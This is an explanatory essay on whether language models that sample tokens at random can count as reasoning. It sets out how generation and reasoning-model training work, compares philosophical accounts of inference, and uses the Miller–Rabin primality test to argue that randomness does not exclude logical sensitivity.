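# Can a process that samples words at random count as reasoning? The argument from stochastic generation and the evidence about language models

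## How a language model produces text, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. The program takes some writing as input, calculates how probable each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It normally picks at random, but picks more probable words more often.

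Some people conclude that such a program cannot reason, because a lottery over words is the wrong kind of process for getting from premises to a conclusion, however sensible the result looks. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, try to make precise a related suspicion, that a language model is only "an impressive improv artist" because nothing in its basic design makes it plan ahead or backtrack. Others think it is nearly settled that language models can reason. The philosopher Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, argues that they are the only AI systems with substantial success at reasoning across many subjects. The disagreement also has practical effects. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, quotes academic publishers' rules for authors, which as of April 2026 described these systems as "unable to replicate human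 creative and critical thinking".

### From text to scores

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. In English, most common words are single tokens. Words in other languages are split more often. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, including three for the word "Trägheit" (inertia). Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary.

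The program replaces each input token with a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that roughly places the token in a space of meanings. A neural network then transforms these lists, layer after layer, by multiplying and adding. In the transformer, the usual design, the processing at each position can draw on every earlier position, so a word near the end of a long document can depend on one near the beginning. Training sets the multipliers, which are called weights. Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

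The network outputs one score for each token in the vocabulary. A high score means that the token fits well as the next one. Nothing up to this point is random, because the same weights, input and arithmetic give the same scores.

### Probabilities, sampling and temperature

To hold a lottery the program needs probabilities, positive numbers that add up to one. A formula called the softmax supplies them. For a token *i* with score *s*ᵢ,

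*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

where exp is the exponential function, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and *T* is the temperature, a number that the operator chooses.

A toy vocabulary might have three tokens, "blue", "grey" and "green", with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, the program first doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0. The exponential function magnifies the wider gaps between them, so the probability of "blue" rises to about 0.87.

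| Temperature | "blue" (score 2) | "grey" (score 1) | "green" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to slightly more than one.)

Sampling means drawing one token according to these probabilities. At temperature 1, the program draws "green" about one time in eleven. Near zero, it practically always takes the most probable token. Temperature is applied after the network computes its scores, so it doesn't change the scores for a given input. It also leaves the order of the candidates the same.

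Operators could remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, but they mostly choose not to. Jurafsky and Martin explain that always taking the top token tends to produce generic and repetitive text. Sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities causes a different problem. Each odd token is improbable, but there are so many that sampling picks one often enough to spoil sentences. Operators commonly compromise by lowering the temperature or excluding the least probable tokens.

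The role of chance also varies from token to token. The random draw matters most when many continuations would fit, because the probability is spread among them. If only one continuation makes sense, a good model gives it nearly all the probability, so the draw almost always selects it.

At temperature zero, a model's output should in principle be exactly repeatable, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that in ordinary use of SGLang, a program for running language models, it is not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, traces the problem mainly to server load. A server handles users' requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, and this can alter the rounding in the arithmetic. This variation is unrelated to sampling, and the LMSYS team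 showed that engineers can remove it.

### The loop

One pass through the network yields one token, so an answer takes many passes. Suppose a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The program combines the question with any standing instructions from the operator, splits the text into tokens and runs the network. The network gives "Charles" a high probability, and perhaps "The" as well. If the program draws "Charles", it appends that token and runs the network again on the longer text, where "Darwin" is now the likely choice. The loop ends when the program draws a special token that marks the end of the answer. Engineers call this autoregressive generation, meaning that each new token depends on all the text so far, including the model's own earlier output.

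Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a language model in the strict sense is a function from a sequence of tokens to a set of probabilities, and that it does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system. People use the same name for the function and the chatbot. A claim that "the model" does or doesn't reason can therefore concern a single pass of the network or the whole system, including the loop that samples tokens and adds them to the text.

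### Three things called prediction

People often say that language models "just predict the next token". "Predict" here can refer to the training objective, the procedure for generating text, or the computation that the trained weights carry out. Arguments about reasoning frequently shift between these meanings.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network processes an enormous amount of real text. At each position it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual token. In the textbook's example, "So long and thanks for", a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" 0.08, so the penalty is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues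 with "that". Training also involves chance, for instance in which passages come up together, but the weights stay fixed once training is over.

Training a model to predict the next token rewards it for learning long-range structure as well as short-range habits. The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Keeping the sum of next-token penalties low is therefore the same as making whole documents probable. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) states this equivalence with the proviso that it ignores limits on computation. This equivalence doesn't guarantee that training will find the long-range structure in a text.

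During training, the network always sees real text up to the current position, even where it would have predicted something else. When it generates text, it has to build on its own output, including any mistakes, and *Thinking into the Future* (2026) notes this mismatch. Bachmann and Nagarajan insist on distinguishing learning to predict from generating because the two can fail separately. A model may have learned to predict well and still make mistakes while generating, in which case a program that checks its steps and backs up could correct the answer. Such a program won't help if the model never learned to predict well.

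Neither the objective nor the procedure specifies how the model turns a particular text into particular scores. A very old kind of language model is little more than a table of how often each word follows another. It too assigns probabilities to the next word, and one can sample from it in the same loop. A modern network arrives at its probabilities differently, and a description that fits both cannot explain why the network answers questions and the table produces gibberish. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, make a similar point with two imaginary models, one trained on baseball questions and one on baking advice. Both predict tokens, but that alone doesn't explain why the first handles questions about pitchers better than questions about eggs.

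Their second argument is about function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers reworked it for children. Similarly, developers first train a model to predict next tokens and then reshape it to answer questions and give advice, so, on this argument, it has become something more than a next-token predictor. This is a reasonable account of what the systems are for, but it is weak evidence of what they can do, since a thing can have a function and perform it badly. Evidence about the learned computation matters more for that question, as Millière and Buckner argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). They call it a fallacy to infer that a model lacks an ability merely because its operations are statistical calculations or next-token predictions, and they hold that many of the disputes depend at least partly on what networks acquire in training.

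### Chain of thought and reasoning models

A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. When users asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers therefore continue the training, first on examples of instructions with good responses and then on judgements about which of two responses is better. Since late 2024, a further stage focused on reasoning has become central.

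It builds on the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. A school problem might ask how many slices someone eats if they finish two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 each. To answer immediately, the network must get from the question to "48" before writing anything. With a chain of thought, it can first write that the large pizzas give 32 slices and the small ones 16. Those numbers are then part of the input, and only the addition remains. Researchers first obtained such text by putting worked examples into the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin note that current models produce it by default because developers train them to.

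The method is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model's weights to make the correct ones more likely, and repeating this many times on the same questions. The questions must have checkable answers. Lambert's example asks for the sum of the primes below 20. A small program extracts the final number from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the checker runs the code on test cases.

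This training depends on chance in sampling, because if all attempts at a question were identical, there would be nothing to choose between. In the simple version, the reward depends only on the result, so a response that reaches 77 through confused steps gets the same reward as one that reaches it through sound steps.

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use the method successfully. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its training procedure in January 2025. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it trained a preliminary version, R1-Zero, without human-written examples of reasoning, using only rewards for correct answers and for keeping to a set format. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students,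 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over its answers. Its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages. When DeepSeek also rewarded the model for sticking to one language, its scores fell somewhat, so the text that works best for the model is evidently not always the clearest to a reader.

Other companies soon adopted the approach, and the industry came to call the resulting models "reasoning models". The term refers to how a model was made. The jump in R1-Zero's score shows that the training made correct answers much more frequent, but it doesn't show what the network computes to produce them.

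### The two questions

Two questions are in dispute. The first is whether chance in generation excludes reasoning. It concerns a type of process, so a person could try to answer it without testing any model. The second is whether a particular model, with its weights and settings, reasons on particular kinds of problem. The evidence on the second question ranges from altered school exercises to the new mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026. Even if chance does not exclude reasoning, it does not follow that any model reasons. The old table of word pairs samples in the same loop, and nobody supposes that it reasons.

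Whether language models can reason is a separate question from whether they are conscious. Lin, for instance, credits current models with multistep reasoning in bounded domains but denies that they are conscious. Whether models can reason is also separate from whether the words mean anything to them, which Grzankowski and colleagues observe is the question behind the phrase "stochastic parrot". It is at least logically possible to reason with words one doesn't understand. If all glims are tovish and Ned is a glim, then Ned is tovish, and one can draw that conclusion correctly without knowing what a glim is.

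## What counts as reasoning

Whether a language model reasons depends partly on what the word means, and people who disagree about the models often disagree about the word too. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a survey article, traces disputes about these systems to deep disagreements about language and cognition. Four accounts of reasoning cover most of the positions:

- On the output account, reasoning is producing conclusions that the premises support.
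- On the process account, the steps must also depend causally on the logical relations between the contents.
- On the agent account, the reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion.
- On the functional account, reasoning is a reliable, general ability to solve problems that need several dependent steps.

Definitions in machine learning tend to blur these distinctions. Huang and Chang's 2023 survey describes reasoning as thinking "in a logical and systematic way", using evidence and past experience to reach a conclusion. It also allows for informal reasoning, which is less structured and relies on "intuition, experience, and common sense". Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, quotes these passages and complains that their meaning is not clear at all. The complaint is fair, because "thinking" and "logical" are no clearer than "reasoning" when applied to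 a machine, and unstructured intuition hardly fits a definition that requires thinking to be systematic.

Later papers define reasoning in conflicting ways. *Position* (2025), which is about testing models that have only been pretrained, describes reasoning as drawing conclusions from existing information, which arguably includes what a pocket calculator does. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) includes intuitive judgements driven by biases and heuristics, so a quick hunch about a stranger's mood would qualify. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) would exclude that hunch, because it counts only answers that require an explicit procedure of several steps, not those a system can give from memory or by immediate comprehension.

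### Support

Premises can support a conclusion in several ways. In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, as when "It rained last night" and "If it rained last night, the streets are wet" yield "The streets are wet". In induction, one generalises from a sample, as when a doctor expects a drug that helped most patients in a trial to help most others. In abduction, one infers the best explanation of the evidence, as when a mechanic concludes from dim headlights and a slow starter that the battery is flat. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, sets each a different standard. A deduction needs a valid form and true premises, an induction needs an adequate sample, and an abduction needs a simple explanation that covers the facts and stands comparison with its rivals. (Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is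 an LLM actually doing?*, hold that language models only appear to perform abduction.)

One proposition can support another whether or not anyone notices. The philosopher Paul Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, therefore distinguishes an argument, which is a set of propositions, from an inference, which is a movement of thought. The four accounts differ over what has to happen for someone or something to make an inference.

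### The output account and Block's machine

On the output account, a process counts as reasoning if the premises support the conclusion, whatever happens in between. This account is easy to apply, but taken strictly it makes bad reasoning impossible. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, point out that a maths teacher who finds an incorrect inference in a student's work doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. On a more sensible version of the account, a system reasons if it can usually reach supported conclusions from whatever premises it gets.

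The best-known objection to views of this sort comes from the philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He argued against the view that intelligence, by which he meant something like the possession of thought or reason, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He imagined a machine built for typed conversations of up to an hour. Only finitely many such conversations are possible in English, so a very large team could in principle list all those in which one party's replies are sensible throughout. The machine stores this list. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds every conversation that begins with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it keeps only the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks again, and so on.

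The machine can discuss anything, including logic, but Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. If it makes a clever pun, for example, one of them thought of the pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block's verdict does not depend on the random pick. He also describes a version in which the programmers store a single reply to each possible remark, arranged as a branching tree. That machine picks nothing at random, and he considers it no more intelligent than the first.

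One objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block's rough estimate assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences for each of 100 turns, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since his target is a claim about what intelligence is. That is a good defense of a counterexample to a definition. But because the machine would have to be so large, nobody should suspect a real computer of working entirely this way, although one could store answers to many common questions.

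*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that Block's machine reveals its lack of intelligence through its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. But Block stipulates that all the machine's replies are sensible, so the fault would have to lie in something other than their quality.

### The process account

If Block is right, a process counts as reasoning only if it reaches its conclusion in the right way. On the process account, this means that its steps depend causally on the logical relations between their contents.

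A process account of reasoning has to require more than that different premises would have led to a different conclusion, since Block's machine meets that condition by having a separate entry for each conversation. The account also has to exclude association. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith, whom Boghossian discusses, proposes roughly that in reasoning one thought leads to another because of what the thoughts are about. His example is the piping plover, a bird that feigns a broken wing to lure predators from its nest but stops doing so for an animal that has proved harmless. Boghossian answers with a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The content of the first thought brings on the second without supporting it, so the man is associating rather than reasoning.

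Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory of "bare inferential transitions", which Gottlieb and colleagues set out, excludes it with three conditions. A move from one mental state to another is an inference if

1. both states have a sentence-like structure,
2. the system's architecture contains a rule that the two states satisfy because of their structure, and
3. no intervening factor is responsible for the move.

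One such rule is

F(X); if F(X), then G(X); therefore G(X).

An inference rule depends only on the form of the premises, so it applies to chairs, couches and anything else. By contrast, the link that takes someone from "Paris" to "France" connects just those two ideas. A system that follows a bad rule still meets these conditions for inference, though it infers badly. For example, it might conclude "It rained" from "The streets are wet" and "If it rained, the streets are wet", which is a fallacy because a street-cleaning lorry could have wet the streets.

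Other process accounts are looser. Gottlieb and colleagues also describe Cameron Buckner's view that inference is a refined form of association based on similarity. Lions normally leave giraffes alone, but some have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick them. These lions recognise new cases by their resemblance to old ones, and Buckner counts this as inference although it involves no formal rule. How much a process account excludes therefore depends on how much structure it requires.

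### The agent account and the regress

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, starts with a person who wakes up, remembers that it rained, concludes that the streets are wet and chooses shoes accordingly. The inference is quick and almost automatic, but it is still something the person does. Boghossian argues that it is an inference because it meets what he calls the taking condition, on which inferring "necessarily involves the thinker taking his premises to support his conclusion" (quoted in Smithies, *Inference Without the Taking Condition*). The thinker must also draw the conclusion because he takes the premises to support it.

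In a later paper, Boghossian explains why one might want such a demanding notion. Someone who infers makes the premises her basis for believing the conclusion, and others can judge that basis good or bad and hold her responsible for it. Digestion can also go well or badly, but people aren't responsible for it because they don't control it. By this standard, young children infer, but animals and the human visual system don't. Boghossian argues that machines don't either, because people hold at most their designers, builders or users responsible. So on the agent account, language models don't infer, for a reason that has nothing to do with random sampling and applies equally to a pocket calculator.

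The main difficulty for the taking condition goes back to Lewis Carroll (1895), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise picks a short argument from Euclid and has Achilles write down its two premises and its conclusion:

- (A) If two things both equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle both equal some third length.
- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

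The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to grant this as well, and writes it down as C. The Tortoise grants C but points out that it has not yet accepted that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, so Achilles adds this as D. When the narrator returns much later, Achilles has recorded a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

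If taking the premises to support the conclusion means having a further belief, that belief looks like Achilles's C. Boghossian distinguishes two ways a regress could arise. First, if a thinker infers that the premises support the conclusion, that inference requires a taking of its own, and so on without end. Second, if she has to infer the conclusion from the taking, she needs yet another inference.

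Boghossian answers that basic takings come from intuition: it strikes the thinker that the conclusion follows. A general state of mind can also guide what someone does without any inference. A tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right does so without working it out at each stroke. In quick inferences, Boghossian adds, the taking is tacit, much as practised phone users follow rules they once had to spell out. *Inference and the taking condition* instead treats taking as an aspect of believing the premises, not as a separate belief.

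Several philosophers prefer to do without the taking condition. Wright (2012) concludes that it should be dropped, Smithies argues that an account of inference doesn't need it, and Broome (2012) sets it aside to consider reasoning as rule-following. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, starts from the observation that nobody can rationally draw a conclusion while judging the inference to be bad. Boghossian counts this in favour of takings, since they would explain it.

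The tennis example seems to stop the regress, but it also brings the agent account closer to its rival. A taking that guides a step without serving as a premise works much like a rule in the system's architecture. The agent account still adds the requirement that the step be the thinker's own act, for which she can answer.

### The functional account

On the functional account, a system reasons if it reliably solves problems in which later steps depend on earlier ones, and does so across many subjects and on new examples. Suppose a train leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes, and buses leave the arrival station on the hour and the half-hour. To find the next bus after the train arrives, one first has to work out that it arrives at 11:05. Harder problems have longer chains of such steps.

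*Measuring AI Reasoning* takes this idea from the philosopher John Locke, who wrote that when the mind cannot compare two ideas directly, it has to search for others that connect them, and that we call this search reasoning. The length and shape of the search then depend on how difficult the problem is.

A related definition makes chance part of reasoning. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) describes a model as drawing an intermediate text *r* in response to a prompt *x*, and then an answer *y*. The probability of an answer is a sum over all the intermediate texts that could lead to it:

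*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σᵣ *p*(*r* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*)

Suppose a model asked about the bus writes the correct arrival time in 80% of its attempts, and then answers "11:30" in 95% of those. In the other 20% it writes a wrong time, but still answers "11:30" in 10% of those. Its chance of giving the right answer is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78. The formula is a helpful description, but it holds for any program that writes something before it answers, even gibberish. The survey's description also includes verifying the intermediate steps, which the formula leaves out. To distinguish reasoning, we have to add the requirement that the answers are reliably right.

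### Four hard cases

An automated theorem prover is a program that applies rules of inference to axioms until it derives the statement its user wants. Its steps depend only on logical form, so it fully satisfies the process account. It also satisfies the functional account, but only within its formal language. It fails the agent account because nobody holds it responsible for anything.

Block's machine also satisfies the functional account, at least if I don't need to look inside it, because it gives the right reply when asked about trains and buses.

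The definition excludes the machine only if it also restricts the method, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* does by setting memorised answers aside. Block discusses a similar condition, which requires an intelligent system to avoid explosive growth in the search it needs. He replies that anyone who adds such a condition concedes his point, because the definition then concerns internal processing.

A student who recites a memorised proof produces a conclusion that the premises support. But she produces each line because she remembers that it follows the previous one on the page, and she would have memorised a misprint too. The computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas requires right answers for the right reasons, so her recital does not meet his standard. She also fails the functional test when the teacher sets a different problem. If she follows the argument as she recites it, she may count as reasoning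 on the process and agent accounts, even though her words are the same.

The last case is someone who guesses and then checks. Asked for a factor of 391, she tries 17, multiplies it by 23 and gets 391. She may have had no reason to try 17, or may have chosen it with dice. She accepts the answer because of the multiplication, which depends on the right relations between the numbers and which she takes to settle the question. Boghossian makes a similar point against Mark Richard. Richard describes a man whose light won't go on and who suddenly finds himself believing that he pulled out a wire when changing the bulb. Richard holds the man responsible because he can go on to check the belief. Boghossian answers that the checking is itself explicit reasoning.

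| Case | Output | Process | Agent | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in its formal language |
| Block's machine | Yes | No | No | Yes, unless the method matters |
| Student reciting a proof | For this proof only | No | No | No |
| Person who guesses and checks | Yes | Yes, in the check | Yes, in the check | Yes, if it usually works |

### Whether the accounts exclude chance

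The output account allows any amount of chance because it allows any method. Under its strict version, a single lucky answer would count as reasoning. The version about capacities is harder to satisfy by luck because the system has to keep succeeding.

The functional account requires reliability, meaning how often a system succeeds. A procedure can be very reliable even if some of its steps are random, and removing the randomness does not prevent consistent errors.

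On the process account, a conclusion reached entirely by chance is not a product of reasoning, because it doesn't depend on the premises. Chance can still play some part. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a mind may contain a rule that describes only a small percentage of its actual transitions, because performance errors interfere with the rest. Their third condition is harder to meet, since one could regard a random draw as an intervening factor. Whether it is one depends on how much the draw contributes to the conclusion. If a rule has already made one conclusion overwhelmingly probable, it is natural to attribute the result to the rule.

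Gottlieb and colleagues compare changing a language model's temperature to fitting someone's brain with electrodes that make them think of food during arithmetic. The electrodes would disrupt inferences and associations alike, so the disruption would not show which of the two the person was making before.

The agent account comes closest to ruling out chance, because it requires an inference to be something the thinker does and controls, and a thought that merely occurs to someone doesn't meet that requirement. But a random event may still supply a candidate, as the dice do for the person looking for a factor, provided that the thinker then accepts it for a reason.

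### Whether an outside test could show that an account is met

Under the output and functional accounts, examiners can test whether a system reasons by setting it enough new problems and marking the answers. They don't need to look inside the system.

The process account is harder to test, because Block's machine would pass any behavioural test that lasts no more than an hour. Behavioural tests can still provide indirect evidence about the process, since no real computer could hold Block's table.

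Gottlieb and colleagues propose a different outside test, based on what can change a transition. Someone who was once sick after eating lutefisk may feel ill at the smell of it, even after learning that poison caused the sickness. Reasons can change an inference but not an association, which weakens through repeated exposure without the bad result or through a new experience of the opposite value. They liken further pretraining of a language model to repeated exposure, and training on human ratings to attaching a new value. Telling a model something in a chat looks more like giving it a reason, but they deny that it is. They argue that a reason can move a thinker only if she believes it, and a chat doesn't change the weights, where a model's beliefs would have to be. They conclude that language models probably only associate, if they think at all.

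The paper's treatment of chat is its weak point. The paper grants that a model shown 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7, which then continues with 4 → 9, doesn't seem to be learning by association. People often reason from suppositions that they hold only for the length of an argument, and Boghossian counts this as inference. If a model can do something similar with the text in front of it, its fixed weights don't rule out reasoning.

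On the agent account, behaviour can be some evidence that a person is reasoning, for instance when they withdraw a conclusion after learning that the premises don't support it. Boghossian excludes machines because nobody holds them responsible, so a machine that did the same would still fail his standard, however well it answered test questions.

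## Does it follow from random sampling that a model cannot reason?

Boghossian excludes machines for a reason unrelated to chance, but other authors base their arguments partly on it. Floridi and colleagues, who give one of the fullest recent versions, hold that language models have a "stochastic core" (one that works by chance) and that the models' answers only look like inferences to the best explanation.

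Floridi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model answers that the battery may be weak or the engine oil thick, and that the battery is the more likely cause. A mechanic who said this would have compared two hypotheses. According to Floridi and colleagues, the model strings together probable sentences about car trouble, and it ends by naming a most likely cause because people usually do. They add that inquiry has two stages, thinking up hypotheses and testing them, and that a model without outside help reaches only the first.

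Other authors make a similar move. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Quattrociocchi and colleagues, describes text generation as "stochastic path completion" and concludes that models simulate only the surface of a thinker who forms judgements. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, are friendlier to the models but put the step more bluntly. Since the models' statements depend on probabilities and not on causal reasoning, they write, "they remain incapable of logically valid and sound deductive reasoning". (They go on to suggest that models might reason with vague truth values instead.)

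### The missing premise

The core of the argument is:

1. A language model produces text by drawing tokens at random, using probabilities that it learned from text.
2. A system reasons only if the logical relations between premises and conclusions affect which conclusions it reaches.
3. Therefore, a language model does not reason.

The requirement about logical relations comes from the process account of reasoning. People who prefer the output or functional account can reject it. Even if it is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the two premises leave open whether a process that draws words at random can be sensitive to logical relations. The argument needs the further premise that *no process with random steps can be sensitive to logical relations*.

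Without it, the argument makes the same mistake as concluding that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers that strike strings, a fallacy that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes.

Floridi and colleagues answer five objections, none of which is about why a process that involves chance couldn't reason. Several are that the paper's view of models is too generous. One, for instance, is that models infer nothing, so they shouldn't be compared with people who infer explanations. Floridi and colleagues reply that they mean only an analogy, though a systematic one, since the models learned from human explanations. They answer the objection that models have no grasp of causes by saying that a model can learn from text to associate smoke with fire, even without physical experience such as pushing a cup off a table. They grant that weaker models often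 produce incoherent answers, but note that better ones do so much less.

A more serious objection is that models sometimes beat people at reasoning tasks, such as analogy puzzles. Floridi and colleagues reply that the model may have been trained on similar puzzles, like a student who has learned a template and is lost when the format changes. The last objection is that their analysis covers only models that complete text token by token. They answer that such models include OpenAI's GPT-5.1, whose "reasoning" consists of further tokens that serve as a hidden scratchpad. They add that if a future model had a separate "abduction engine", this would only show that the token-completing part needed one.

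The reply about templates may well be right about some models. But it is about what a model has learned, so it would apply equally to a model that never sampled. The same is true of the paper's other complaints, such as that models have no contact with the physical world and don't check what they say.

### Models as Markov kernels

Højer reaches a similar conclusion with more mathematics. He treats a language model as a Markov kernel, a rule that assigns to each input a probability distribution over outputs. The input *x* is the context, which consists of at most the last *L* tokens of the text so far, and the output *y* is the next token. Højer writes κ(*y* | *x*) for the probability of *y* given *x*. Since the probability of each next token depends only on the context, generation is a Markov chain, a random process in which the current state alone determines the probability of each next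 state.

On this view, a model that seems to follow logic merely has a kernel with certain regularities, and Højer proposes measures for two of them. The first is transformation invariance:

*V*(κ(· | *x*), κ(· | *t*(*x*))) ≤ ε

Here *t* is any change to the context that preserves its logic, and *V* is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities before and after the change. Suppose the prompt is "If Rex is a dog, Rex barks. Rex is a dog. Does Rex bark?" and the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to "yes" and 0.05 to "no". If renaming the dog Bella changes these to 0.80 and 0.20, the distance is 0.15. A logical reasoner should ignore the name, so ε should be close to zero.

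The other measure is inferential invariance:

κ(*y* | *x*) ≥ 1 − δ

This must hold whenever *y* follows from *x* by a given rule, such as modus ponens ("if P then Q; P; therefore Q"), and it must still hold after the same harmless changes. In the example, δ must be at least 0.20 to cover both dogs.

This second measure only makes sense for questions with a single right answer. Suppose the context contains three statements: if it rained, the streets are wet; if it rained, the grass is wet; and it rained. Two conclusions follow by modus ponens, but their probabilities can't add up to more than one, so even a perfect logician would get a poor score on at least one of them.

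Højer argues that training enforces neither regularity, because it fits the model to its data and nothing guarantees that the result will be logically consistent. That is true, but people reason without guarantees too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) points out that people's performance on logic problems depends heavily on what the problems are about. Højer also grants that nobody knows whether language models can enforce logical structure in principle. So ε and δ could still be tiny for one model and large for another, and we have to test models on altered problems to find out.

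The Markov description can't settle whether a model can reason either, because it fits any finite computer with a source of random numbers. A computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible states. If it runs without outside input, its next state depends only on its present state and the next random numbers, so it is a Markov chain. Without the random numbers, it is still a Markov chain, but every transition has a probability of 0 or 1. An automated theorem prover is therefore a Markov chain, even though its steps depend only on logical form.

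When a language model is described as a Markov chain, its present state is the whole context, including every step in its chain of thought that still fits. The next token can therefore depend on earlier steps in an argument, even though textbooks call Markov chains "memoryless". Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, calculates that a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of only 100 tokens. Nobody could store separate probabilities for each, so the network has to calculate them. The process account concerns how it does that, and calling the result a kernel doesn't explain it.

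### Random steps that respect logic

The missing premise is false. A counterexample is the Miller–Rabin test, which programs use to find the large prime numbers that cryptography needs. To test an odd number *n*, a program does the following:

1. It writes *n* − 1 as 2ˢ × *d*, where *d* is odd.
2. It picks a base *a* at random from 1 to *n* − 1.
3. It computes the remainder of *a*ᵈ on division by *n*, then squares that remainder and reduces it again, until it has *s* remainders.
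4. If the first remainder is 1, or any of them is *n* − 1, the number passes. Otherwise the program declares it composite, meaning not prime.

A prime always passes the test. By a theorem of Fermat's, if *n* is prime, then *a* raised to the power *n* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. Squaring the last remainder in the list gives the remainder for this power, which is 1. For a prime, the only remainders whose square leaves a remainder of 1 are 1 and *n* − 1. Working backwards from the final 1, we therefore either reach *n* − 1 or find that every remainder in the list is 1.

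When *n* = 25, *n* − 1 is 24 = 2³ × 3, so the program computes three remainders. With base 2 they are 8, 14 and 21. The first isn't 1 and none is 24, so 25 is composite. With base 7 the first two are 18 and 24, so 25 passes even though it is composite. Only 1, 7, 18 and 24 of the 24 possible bases let 25 pass, so one round gives the wrong answer one time in six. Mathematicians have proved that any odd composite number passes a round with probability at most 1/4. Twenty independent rounds therefore reduce the chance of a mistake to at most (1/4)²⁰, or about 1 in 10¹².

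The verdict "composite" is always correct. Once base 2 has given 8, 14 and 21, it follows that 25 is not prime, even though the program chose the base at random. So a process with a random step can produce a valid deduction, because the validity depends on the mathematical relations between the numbers.

A critic could reply that chance only decides where this program looks, whereas a language model draws the words of its answer at random. That difference is real, but it doesn't make the argument's premise true. Suppose a machine works out what follows from some premises, prints the right conclusion with a probability of 0.99 and otherwise prints some other sentence. If its user changes the premises, its most likely output changes to match. A second machine draws from the same fixed list of sentences whatever the premises are. Both machines draw their answers at random, but only the first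 is sensitive to logic, because its probabilities depend on what follows from the premises.

A language model could be like the first machine, because its network calculates the probabilities before any draw takes place. If the same question gets two different answers on two occasions, Aboulalaâ notes, that is because the draws differed and not because the model "reasons differently". (Small chances of error could still accumulate over a long text, but that would make reasoning unreliable, which is a different complaint.)

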